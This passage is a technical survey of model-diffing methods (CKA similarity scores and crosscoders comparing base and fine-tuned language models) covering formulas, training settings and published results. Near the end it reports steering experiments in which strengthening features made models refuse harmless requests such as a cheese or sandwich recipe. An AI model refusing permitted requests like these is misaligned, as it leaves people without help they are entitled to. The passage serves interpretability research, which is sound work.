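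Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, found a similar curve in Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned eight copies, one for each translation direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs each. Average CKA with the base model was about 0.99 in layers 0 to 11, between 0.92 and 0.96 in layers 12 to 27, and between 0.64 and 0.74 in layers 28 to 36.

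Gain and colleagues also calculated CKA separately for the source sentence and its translation. At layer 36, the results for the four models that translate out of English were as follows.

| Translation from English into | Source text: CKA with base | Source text: CKA with the other three | Translation: CKA with base | Translation: CKA with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
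| Bengali | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Tamil | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Telugu | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

On the English source text, the four models that translate out of English differ a good deal from the base model but hardly at all from each other. This shared change seems to come from learning to translate out of English, whatever the target language. On the translations, each of these models is about as far from the other three as from the base model. The four models that translate into English stay much closer together on their translations, with CKA between 0.78 and 0.89 at the same layer.

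This difference matches what happened when Gain and colleagues merged models by combining their weights. Merging the four models that translate into English gave an average BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) of 21 to 22, about twice the base model's 10.8. Merging the four that translate out of English gave 0.3 to 3.6, against 2.3 for the base model and 12.6 to 29.2 for the separate fine-tuned models. This match doesn't prove that the difference in geometry caused the failure. Restoring a language's own upper layers improved translation, which is some more direct evidence, but Gain and colleagues call this support preliminary.

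The scores for the last layers are also hard to interpret. On translations out of English, CKA with the base model is 0.85 to 0.88 at layer 35 and then collapses at layer 36. The study numbers the layers of this 36-layer model from 0 to 36, as does a widely used software library that records its last entry after the model's final normalisation. If the study did the same, some of the collapse may come from the normalisation, which can shrink a dominant direction that had hidden other differences. The reported averages are hard to reconcile with the single-layer scores. Layers 34 and 35 score about 0.9 on these translations, so layers 28 to 33 would have to average about 0.63 to give the reported average of 0.64.

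### Whether the most changed layers matter most

The layer with the lowest CKA may not be where the model learned its new task. Li, Sen and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation.

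They measured the change in three ways. The first was CKA at every layer, computed on individual tokens. The second was the KL divergence between the two models' attention patterns, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The third was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to see whether the right answer can already be read from them.

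Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching (EAP) to find the parts of the model that the task depends on. For each connection between two components, such as an attention head and a later MLP, EAP uses gradients to estimate how much the task score would change if the signal along that connection came from a corrupted input. To corrupt an input, they replaced the words that expressed sentiment, the answer to the question, or the whole English sentence with mask tokens, depending on the task. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections for each model and task.

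EAP only estimates these effects. Actually replacing the signals in the top 400 connections reduced task performance by 79 to 86%. Replacing them in 400 random connections had a smaller but still substantial effect, reducing performance by 44 to 67%.

In every model and task, CKA showed the largest change in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The logit lens also showed most of the change in later layers. Changes in attention were spread across more layers and varied between models and tasks. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers. The layers whose attention changed most did not necessarily have the most important connections, and Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change correlates only weakly with its causal relevance.

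That conclusion is plausible but loosely supported. Li and colleagues report no correlation coefficient for it, and their main comparison is between EAP scores and attention change. The CKA curves are in an appendix, in a separate figure from the EAP scores, so the evidence about CKA is indirect.

We should also expect some mismatch, because the two methods measure different things. EAP finds the connections that the fine-tuned model uses, including any it inherited unchanged. A layer that could already recognise sentiment in the base model could be essential to the fine-tuned classifier and still have a CKA of nearly 1. CKA reflects any change in the arrangement of activations, whether or not the task needs it. Running EAP on both models to find which connections became more important would be a more direct test.

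Another experiment in the study gives a practical reason to measure more than the size of the change. Fine-tuning a model on one task generally made it worse at a different kind of task, and the drop tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more of their important components. When Li and colleagues froze the shared components during fine-tuning, performance on the second task improved in all nine combinations they tried, by 2% to 84% relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

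Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used small models and few tasks. Like Gain and colleagues, they used supervised training on narrow tasks, so the curves from both studies may not hold for broad chat training or for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own outputs.

### How well the scores track behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared CKA, three versions of CCA including the projection-weighted one, and an older measure called the orthogonal Procrustes distance. They argued that a good similarity score should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to changes that don't.

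To compute the Procrustes distance, centre both tables of activations and scale each so that its squared entries add up to 1. Then rotate one table to fit the other as closely as possible and add up the squared differences that remain:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{R}\lVert Y - XR\rVert_F^2 = 2 - 2\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_*$$

Here $R$ can be any rotation or reflection, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The distance is 0 if a rotation or reflection makes the tables match, and 2 if every column of one table is uncorrelated with every column of the other.

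Ding and colleagues first compared BERT models pretrained from different random seeds, expecting layer 7 of one model to be close to layer 7 of another. Projection-weighted CCA instead placed the two layers farther apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in its own model. CKA did better, placing them closer together than layers 4 and 7 of the same model. The Procrustes distance could make such distinctions only between layers four or five apart.

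In the next test, which CKA failed, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. They measured how well a simple classifier could still read sentiment from what was left, and counted the loss as detected once a score exceeded the typical distance between two models with different seeds. Projection-weighted CCA detected it after 55% of the components were gone, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%. The Procrustes distance detected it at 85%, when accuracy was 70%. CKA detected it only at 97%, when accuracy was 63% (guessing would give 50%).

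The tests did not include SVCCA, but based on its formula, it would probably be even worse at detecting deleted directions. The remaining directions would still match their originals perfectly, so the score would stay at 1 no matter how many were deleted.

They then measured how well each distance ranked models or layers by differences in capability. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

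| What varied | Ability measured | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Reading sentiment from the layer | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Pretraining seed and number of deleted directions | Reading sentiment from the layer | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentence pairs that defeat a common shortcut | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
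| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a test of antonyms | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a test of numbers | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The third row, the most relevant to fine-tuning, covers 100 copies of one BERT model fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. The copies performed about equally well on ordinary test examples, but their accuracy on the harder sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three scores reflected part of this difference, even though they were computed only from activations on ordinary text. None of them was much use in the last two rows, where the pretraining seed also varied.

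The Procrustes distance did consistently well, though it wasn't always the best. Ding and colleagues attribute its advantage over CKA to the heavy weight CKA gives the largest directions. In the previous section's example of two layers that share one dominant direction while the other 99 are unrelated, CKA is 0.99, but the Procrustes distance is about 1.0, halfway along its range. In the example where fine-tuning adds a new direction that is active on 1% of tokens, however, the distance is only 0.0025, so the Procrustes distance would miss a rare new feature just as CKA does.

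### Changing CKA while behaviour stays the same

A score can also change a great deal when behaviour doesn't. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that in many cases it is easy to alter a network's representations so that CKA changes but the network's function does not. As the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes, they took two identical sets of activations and moved a single data point in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained as easy to separate as before. They could also alter several layers to produce CKA values chosen in advance, with the network's function almost unaffected.

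An example shows how one point can have such an effect. Suppose the activations of 10,000 tokens vary equally along 100 directions, and a copy of the table is identical except that one token's activation is 100 times the usual length. That token accounts for about half the total variance in the copy, and nearly all of it once CKA squares the variance along each direction. CKA between the original and the copy is about 0.10, even though the other 9,999 tokens are the same. Debiased CKA falls less, to about 0.58.

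An outlier can also hide a difference. If both models have the same extreme token and all the other activations are unrelated, ordinary CKA is about 0.97. The first token in a text is often such an outlier in left-to-right language models, so it makes sense to leave it out or to report the score with and without it.

### A coarse description

Defenders of these scores can reply that nobody should have expected them to measure behaviour. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that similarity analysis doesn't give absolute facts about a model. They saw its advantage as comparing representations without deciding in advance what kind of information to look for. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) similarly interprets its own CKA results as showing that layers preserve a similar geometry, not that one layer is an exact copy of another.

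A good argument for a score computed from the activations is that it might pick up a difference nobody thought to test, as happened with the 100 BERT models. Ding and colleagues point out that comparing two models by their accuracy on a small set of tests may miss what changed. Davari and colleagues' manipulations were also deliberate, whereas ordinary fine-tuning does not aim at a particular CKA value.

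This defence works when a researcher uses CKA to decide where to look, but not when someone cites a CKA of 0.99 as evidence that fine-tuning did nothing important, or a CKA of 0.6 as an explanation of a new behaviour. CKA scores also have no natural unit, a criticism that *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes when comparing CKA with model stitching. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer and measures how well the combination performs, and a drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than a drop in CKA.

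Another alternative keeps CKA but changes the inputs. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (2023) compares pretrained and fine-tuned models using both CKA and a score called STIR. Computing STIR starts with constructing new inputs that one model represents almost the same way as the original inputs. STIR is the CKA between the other model's activations on the original inputs and on the new ones. A low value means the second model represents the two sets of inputs differently, even though the first represents them almost identically. An ordinary comparison on fixed text could easily miss this difference.

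### Reporting a score

A CKA of 0.90 between a base model and its fine-tuned version means little without other scores to compare it with. The most useful comparison is with a second run of the same fine-tuning that uses a different random seed, because CKA between the two runs shows how much of the change is repeatable. *Pretrained Event Classification Model for High Energy Physics Analysis* (2024) similarly trains a group of particle-physics networks for each task to see how much CKA varies with the random starting weights.

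A model fine-tuned from the same base for the same number of steps, but on data unrelated to the behaviour of interest, can serve as a control. If its CKA with the base model on the same text is also 0.90, the original score may reflect only the effect of further training. Ding and colleagues' baseline, the distance between models pretrained from different seeds, is too lenient here. Such models differ far more than a base model and its fine-tuned version usually do, so even an important change could fall below the threshold.

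Choosing the text needs as much care as choosing the baselines. Wu and colleagues ran their models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, while Phang and colleagues used examples from each fine-tuning task. Scores on these two kinds of text measure different things, so a report should include both general text and text that elicits the new behaviour. For a chat model, the second kind consists of prompts that trigger the behaviour followed by answers that show it, with both models reading the same answers. Scoring the prompt and the answer separately also helps. Averaging over the source sentence and its translation would have hidden the sharpest contrast in Gain and colleagues' results.

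It is best to use several datasets of each kind and to state how many texts went into each score. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* averages each sentence into one vector of 768 numbers and gives an input of 100 sentences as an example. With 100 vectors of that length, ordinary CKA would be about 0.88 for pure noise.

A score also needs an interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recomputes the score. Ding and colleagues resampled whole models. Resampling tokens instead brings back the bias that debiased CKA removes, because some tokens appear more than once in a new sample and match their duplicates perfectly. A safer method is to divide the documents into separate groups (ten, for example), compute debiased CKA for each and report the spread. This also keeps tokens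 from the same document together. If the budget allows several fine-tuning runs, the spread across runs is also worth reporting because it measures a different source of uncertainty.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to give medical advice. At layer 20, debiased CKA with the base model is 0.98 on general text and 0.80 on medical conversations, and no group of documents differs from these values by more than 0.02. A second run gives nearly the same values, and CKA between the two runs is 0.96 on the medical conversations. An unrelated fine-tune on legal contracts has a CKA of 0.97 with the base model on the same conversations. The developer can conclude that the medical training changed how layer 20 arranges medical text, that the change is repeatable, and that it is larger than further training alone would explain. If the legal fine-tune had also scored 0.80, the developer would have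 little reason to connect the drop with medicine. The developer could not tell from the scores in either case whether the advice had become better or more dangerous.

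## Training a crosscoder and sorting its features into shared and exclusive

A similarity score can show that fine-tuning changed layer 20, but it doesn't identify the concepts that changed there. A crosscoder is meant to find them by splitting both models' activations into one common list of features. It extends the sparse autoencoder, an earlier tool that does the same for a single model.

### Sparse dictionaries

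Each layer's activation in Gemma 2 2B is a vector of 2,304 numbers, so at most 2,304 directions can be at right angles to each other. Language models appear to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do this by using directions that overlap slightly, which causes few problems because only a small share of the concepts are present on any one token. If so, each activation is roughly the sum of a few directions from a very large set.

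A sparse autoencoder tries to recover that list from examples. Its encoder compares the activation with a separate reading vector for each feature and outputs a strength, which is zero for most features. Its decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts all these vectors to reduce a loss, which Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write as

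$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \lVert d_j \rVert$$

averaged over tokens. Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt version, $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction. The squared error rewards accurate rebuilding. The L1 penalty charges for every feature in use, at a price set by $\lambda$, so training favours explanations with few features. The penalty includes the length of the direction because training could otherwise avoid most of the charge by making every strength tiny and every direction very long.

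The invented pair of models from the first section shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The new direction has a value of 5 on the tokens where it fires, so a dictionary without a feature for it has a squared error of 25 on each of them. A feature with a direction of length 1 and strength $f$ reduces the error to $(5-f)^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda f$. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest at $f = 4.5$, where it is 4.75. This is far below 25, but the dictionary underestimates the feature's strength by 0.5, an effect called shrinkage.

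### One strength, two directions

A crosscoder's encoder reads the base model's activation $h^B$ and the fine-tuned model's activation $h^F$ together and computes a single strength for each feature:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^B \cdot h^B + e_j^F \cdot h^F + b_j\right)$$

The vectors $e_j^B$ and $e_j^F$ are the feature's reading vectors, $b_j$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each model then has its own decoder, which combines the same strengths with that model's directions and a constant vector $c$:

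$$\hat h^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B + c^B \qquad \hat h^F = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^F + c^F$$

The shared strength is what makes a feature comparable across the models. If a feature fires on sarcastic remarks, $d_j^B$ shows what accompanies sarcasm in the base model's activations and $d_j^F$ shows what accompanies it in the fine-tuned model's. The loss that Lindsey and colleagues introduced adds up both models' errors and penalises both directions:

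$$L = \lVert h^B - \hat h^B \rVert^2 + \lVert h^F - \hat h^F \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^B \rVert + \lVert d_j^F \rVert \right)$$

A crosscoder is almost the same as an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two activations stacked into one vector of double width. But the stacked autoencoder would penalize the length of the combined direction, $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^B \rVert^2 + \lVert d_j^F \rVert^2}$, whereas the crosscoder penalizes the sum of the two lengths, $\lVert d_j^B \rVert + \lVert d_j^F \rVert$.

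Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. Per unit of strength, the separate penalty is 1.1 and falls to 1 if the base direction disappears, a saving of 0.1. The combined penalty is 1.005, so removing the base direction saves only 0.005. Real features usually correlate slightly with something in the other model, and a short direction there reduces the error a little. With the combined penalty, keeping that direction costs almost nothing, so it stays. With the separate penalty, each unit of length costs the same down to zero, so training removes any direction that doesn't reduce the error enough. (The same pressure can remove a direction that the base model really does use, which is one source of false exclusives.)

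The combined penalty also favors shared features. Two exclusive features of length 1 that always fire together add 2 to the penalty, but merging them into one shared feature reduces this to 1.41. When the lengths are penalized separately, the total is 2 either way. Lindsey and colleagues still recommend considering the combined version when model-specific features are unimportant, because it reconstructs activations more accurately with the same number of active features.

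### Choosing the strongest features instead

BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues developed for sparse autoencoders, replaces the L1 penalty with a direct limit on the number of active features. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it computes $f_j(\lVert d_j^B \rVert + \lVert d_j^F \rVert)$ for every feature on every token, keeps the $n \times k$ largest values in the batch and sets the other strengths to zero. With 2,048 tokens and $k = 200$, it keeps 409,600 values, an average of 200 per token, so a simple token might use 50 features and a complicated one 400.

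After training, the crosscoder must handle single tokens without a batch to rank, so it uses a fixed threshold. This threshold is the smallest value kept in each training batch, averaged over batches. It leaves about $k$ active features per token on text similar to the training data.

One advantage of the method is that it doesn't penalize length, so a feature's direction for a model shrinks to zero only if it doesn't help to rebuild that model's activations. Strengths don't shrink either (in the invented example, the best strength is 5). Another advantage is that the researcher can choose the number of active features. With an L1 penalty, that number depends on $\lambda$, which has to be tuned by trial and error. In their L1 run, Minder and colleagues had about 112 active features per token after one pass through the data and raised the penalty slightly to bring the number down to 101.

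BatchTopK is also biased toward shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK selects the shared feature because its total reduction across the two models is 1.2. When they selected features separately for each model, the number of apparently exclusive features increased, but the number that passed their tests for being real did not.

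### Settings from three training runs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained the first public crosscoder for comparing a base model with its chat version, using Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues trained larger ones on the same pair. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared chat models from different developers, so their run is useful for choosing settings but doesn't show what fine-tuning does. The table gives Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK run and Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama and Qwen.

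| Setting | Kissane and colleagues | Minder and colleagues | Jiralerspong and Bricken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| Place | Residual stream after layer 13 | Residual stream after layer 13 | Residual stream, middle layers |
| Text | Half web and books, half chat | Half web, half chat | Half web, half chat |
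| Tokens | 400 million | 100 million of each kind, used twice | 100 million pairs, used about twice |
| Features | 16,384 | 73,728 (32 × width) | 131,072 (32 × width) |
| Sparsity method | L1 penalty | BatchTopK | BatchTopK |
| Active features per token | 81 | 100 | 200 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Variance explained | 78% | 88% | 82% |

Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 13 is the fourteenth of Gemma's 26. Kissane and colleagues call the same place the input to layer 14, so a reader could easily compare the wrong layers.

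The mix of training text determines which features the crosscoder can find. If a concept appears on one token in a million, 200 million tokens contain only about 200 examples of it. Adding medical conversations to the mix therefore makes it easier to find a change in medical advice. Chat formatting also affects which features appear. Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's official chat template because its special markers often broke the base model, and labelled the speakers in plain text instead. Minder and colleagues used the official template and found that 40% of the features exclusive to the chat model fired mainly on its markers. They suggest that the plain labels, together with the smaller dictionary, may explain why the earlier crosscoder contained fewer such features.

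Activations with very large norms can dominate the squared error, so Kissane and colleagues leave out the beginning-of-sequence token. Jiralerspong and Bricken exclude any activation whose norm is more than twice the median in its batch, because some of Qwen's activations had norms up to ten times the median, especially at the first position. They also rescale the activations so that both models have the same median norm (64, for a width of 4,096). Without rescaling, the model with larger activations contributes more to the loss, and its decoder directions end up with larger norms.

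Minder and colleagues initialize the crosscoder with the same encoder and decoder weights for both models, so every feature starts out perfectly shared and can become exclusive only through training. The initial length of the directions needs tuning, and they call this choice crucial for training to converge. They used 1.0 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for L1 on Gemma, but the larger Llama 3.1 8B needed 0.3.

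Some features stop firing during training and never recover. Jiralerspong and Bricken count a feature as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens in a row. One way to reduce the number of dead features is to add a loss term, with a weight of about 0.03, that trains them to reconstruct what the active features missed. Another is to start training with a high limit on active features and lower it, for example from 1,000 per token to 200 over the first 5,000 steps. About 5% of the features in the 2026 run were dead, compared with 8% in the L1 run from Minder and colleagues.

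One way to check reconstruction is to compute the share of variance explained for each model separately on held-out text. If the crosscoder reconstructs one model's activations much worse than the other's, its list of differences will be lopsided. A stricter check puts the reconstructed activations back into the model and measures how much worse it predicts the next token. Kissane and colleagues report that their crosscoder recovers 95% of the prediction loss, where 0% is the result of replacing the activations with zeros. Because zeros ruin the model, a high percentage can still leave a large error. The loss rose by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model, so the probability of the correct next token fell by more than a third on a typical token. The list of features will omit any change carried by the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

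Training a crosscoder on small models takes a moderate amount of compute and storage. The Gemma crosscoder has about 680 million weights for a single layer. Minder and colleagues estimate that collecting each model's activations took eight hours on one H100 processor and training each crosscoder took ten hours on an A100. They estimate about 180 processor hours for the whole study. Storing 200 million Gemma activations takes about 0.9 terabytes per model at 16-bit precision. Kissane and colleagues instead kept a shuffled buffer of activations in memory.

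### The relative decoder norm

Once training ends, the lengths of each feature's two directions show which model uses it. The relative decoder norm turns these lengths into a number from 0 to 1. Minder and colleagues, who call it the relative norm difference, define it as

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d^F \rVert - \lVert d^B \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^F \rVert, \lVert d^B \rVert)} + 1\right)$$

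They call a feature exclusive to the base model if the value is between 0 and 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model between 0.9 and 1. The shorter direction is therefore at most a fifth as long as the longer one for an exclusive feature, and at least four fifths as long for a shared feature.

Jiralerspong and Bricken use the name "relative decoder norm" for a simpler formula:

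$$R = \frac{\lVert d^F \rVert}{\lVert d^F \rVert + \lVert d^B \rVert}$$

A feature with length 0.9 in the base model and 1.0 in the fine-tuned model is shared according to both formulas. The first gives $\frac{1}{2}(0.1/1.0 + 1) = 0.55$ and the second gives $1.0/1.9 = 0.53$. The formulas disagree about a feature with lengths of 0.15 and 1.0. The first gives $\frac{1}{2}(0.85/1.0 + 1) = 0.925$, which makes the feature exclusive to the fine-tuned model, but the second gives $1.0/1.15 = 0.87$, which is below the 0.9 cut-off for exclusive features. A cut-off therefore has to be reported with the formula it applies to. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use stricter limits of 0.05 and 0.95 for exclusive features.

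Readers should also check which end of the scale represents which model. Minder and colleagues put the chat model at 1 in their definition, but their tables of example features give chat-only features values below 0.1.

A difference in overall scale between the two models' activations can shift the whole distribution of relative decoder norms. If the fine-tuned model's activations are all 25% longer, a perfectly shared feature has a relative decoder norm of 0.6, at the edge of the shared range. Minder and colleagues observed a milder shift in Gemma. The shift is visible in a histogram of all the values, where the central peak should be close to 0.5.

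The next table shows how features divide in three crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B. The counts for the crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues come from Minder and colleagues, who analysed it using their own cut-offs.

| Class | Relative decoder norm | Kissane and colleagues, L1 | Minder and colleagues, L1 | Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the base model | 0 to 0.1 | 98 | 1,437 | 5 |
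| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 14,652 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Exclusive to the chat model | 0.9 to 1 | 265 | 3,176 | 134 |
| Remaining features | | 1,369 | 15,546 | 11,216 |

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the same layer of the same pair of models, with about the same number of active features, but the L1 crosscoder has 24 times as many chat-only features as the other. The number of exclusive features therefore depends heavily on the sparsity method and doesn't measure how much fine-tuning changed the model. Most of the additional features in the L1 crosscoder failed the tests described in the next section.

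### Features between the cut-offs

The features in the table's last row mostly have values between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9, although some in the two larger crosscoders may be dead. A value of 0.8 means the base model's direction is 0.4 times as long as the fine-tuned model's. Both models represent the concept, but the fine-tuned model does so 2.5 times as strongly. Fine-tuning could have caused this increase, since training can strengthen an existing tendency without adding a new one.

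Researchers usually leave these features out of the analysis. Minder and colleagues concentrate on the chat-only group and acknowledge that the shared and base-only features probably contain important differences too. Anyone with enough time can avoid leaving features out by ranking them all by relative decoder norm and working inwards from both ends. Jiralerspong and Bricken did something similar with a standard crosscoder, taking the 500 most extreme features for each model. The median for Llama's 500 features was 0.88 on their formula, so a cut-off at 0.9 would have discarded more than half of them.

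### The angle between a shared feature's directions

Two decoder vectors can have the same length but point in different directions, so the relative decoder norm alone doesn't show that a shared feature has the same role in both models. The cosine between $d_j^B$ and $d_j^F$ measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The comparison makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version because the two models start with the same coordinates. The cosine means little for an exclusive feature, since one of its vectors is almost zero.

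When a feature fires with strength $f$, it adds $f(d_j^F - d_j^B)$ to the difference between the two rebuilt activations. If both directions have length 1, the added term has length $f\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. At a cosine of 0.5, this length is $f$, the same as for an exclusive feature of length 1. A shared feature with a cosine below 0.5 therefore separates the models more than an exclusive feature of the same length and strength, but someone who reads only the exclusive list will miss it.

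Most shared features point in nearly the same direction in both models. In the Gemma crosscoders, Minder and colleagues found that the cosine between a feature's two directions was above 0.9 for 90% of shared features with the L1 penalty and 61% with BatchTopK. In models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared features with low cosines often fired on a single token or in a specific context, which makes them easier to interpret than many exclusive features.

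### The first results

When Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the relative decoder norms formed three clearly separate groups. Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had very low or negative alignment. The researchers suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, though they did not investigate further.

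Some features exclusive to the base model represented conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, such as dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Lindsey and colleagues say they picked these examples from a group of features that were mostly hard to interpret. They had more success when they started with a token of interest and looked at which features fired on it.

The three groups appeared again in the public replication on Gemma. Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 features specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model, whereas the two groups in Claude were about the same size. They could not tell whether the difference came from the models or from their training setup. One chat-specific feature seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply, while a base-specific one seemed to fire as the assistant began to answer. The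 shared features were easier to interpret but less interesting. One fired at the end of acronyms in parentheses and made a closing parenthesis more likely in both models.

A comment under the post points out that if fine-tuning makes a concept active on every token, the crosscoder can represent it in the constant vector $c^F$ instead of in a feature. Comparing the two constant vectors can reveal such a change.

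Instead of training a crosscoder, Lindsey and colleagues also discuss running a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model over both models' activations to see which features fire in only one model. This shows where the fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new places, but the autoencoder has no feature for a concept that the base model lacks. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are the better choice when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total computation.

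### Labelling and steering

A trained feature is only a number and a set of vectors, so someone has to work out what it represents. The usual method is to run a lot of text through the models, collect the passages where the feature fires most strongly and look for what they have in common. Reading only these passages can make a feature look more specific than it is, so Minder and colleagues read examples from five ranges of activation strength and then wrote new prompts to test each guess.

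Prompts that differ in only one respect work best for identifying what a feature responds to. One chat-only feature did not fire when a user asked about the capital of Switzerland, but reached a strength of 60 when the user asked the model to paraphrase the same question. Another had a strength of 52 on a question about the current price of gold and 0 on one about what determines the current price of gold. Both questions mention gold and its price, so a label such as "gold" or "prices" would not explain the difference, and the feature seems to respond to requests for information the model can't access.

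Researchers use language models to label features when there are thousands of them. Minder and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B ten examples from each third of a feature's range of activation strengths and had it explain the feature. They then tested whether a model could use the explanation to distinguish new passages where the feature fires from similar passages where it doesn't. In the 2026 run, Jiralerspong and Bricken used Claude Opus 4.1 for this work, with about 500,000 queries per experiment, and the average accuracy was 88%.

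A good label describes when a feature fires, but firing doesn't prove that the feature affects what the model writes. Steering tests this by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h^F \leftarrow h^F + \alpha \, f_{\max} \, d_j^F$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation on a reference set of text, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Minder and colleagues steered only on the user's message, then let the chat model answer normally. When they asked how to make cheese and added a feature that fires on requests for harmful instructions, with $\alpha = 1$, the model began by refusing to provide instructions for making cheese at home. A feature for stereotypes needed $\alpha = 5$ and produced a warning about harmful generalisations. In both cases the model went on to discuss cheesemaking.

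The two different refusals are good evidence that the features have separate effects. They don't show how much either feature contributes to ordinary refusals, because steering sets a feature to a strength it would never reach on a question about cheese. Strong steering can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the feature's label. It helps to try several positive and negative values of $\alpha$, to steer with a few unrelated features for comparison, and to check that the text remains coherent.

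### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken developed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary before training to counter the bias toward shared features. In their main run, they assigned 5% of the 131,072 features only to Llama, 5% only to Qwen, and 90% to both. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own features and the shared ones, so a feature reserved for Llama has a decoder vector of exactly zero for Qwen. Researchers no longer need a cut-off to sort features into shared and exclusive, but they have to decide in advance how much of the dictionary to reserve for each model.

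Comparing models with different architectures requires aligning their tokens, because their tokenizers may split text differently. One tokenizer might encode "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". The alignment program extends the shorter piece until both sides contain the same text, then pairs the activations of the last token on each side. This worked for about 99% of 1,000 test texts. The models can also have different widths, since each has its own encoder and decoder vectors.

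On artificial data with known concepts, the new design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives. We would expect this because the design reserves slots for exclusive features whether or not the models differ enough to fill them. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because an auditor can discard them later but can't examine a feature the crosscoder missed.

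Strengthening one feature in Qwen shifted its answers on sensitive topics towards the Chinese government's position, and reversing the feature made the answers more candid. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing on copyright grounds, which the researchers hadn't known to look for. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. But most of the features labelled exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the rest appeared only in certain training runs.

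The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder is not an obvious replacement for the standard version when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", a known problem with earlier crosscoders in which similar features appear as exclusive to each model. They recommend using the method to find candidates, which researchers must then verify by other means.

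## Testing whether an exclusive feature is really new and affects behaviour

Most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder were also present in the base model. The researchers traced this to two errors, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, and developed a check called Latent Scaling that detects both.

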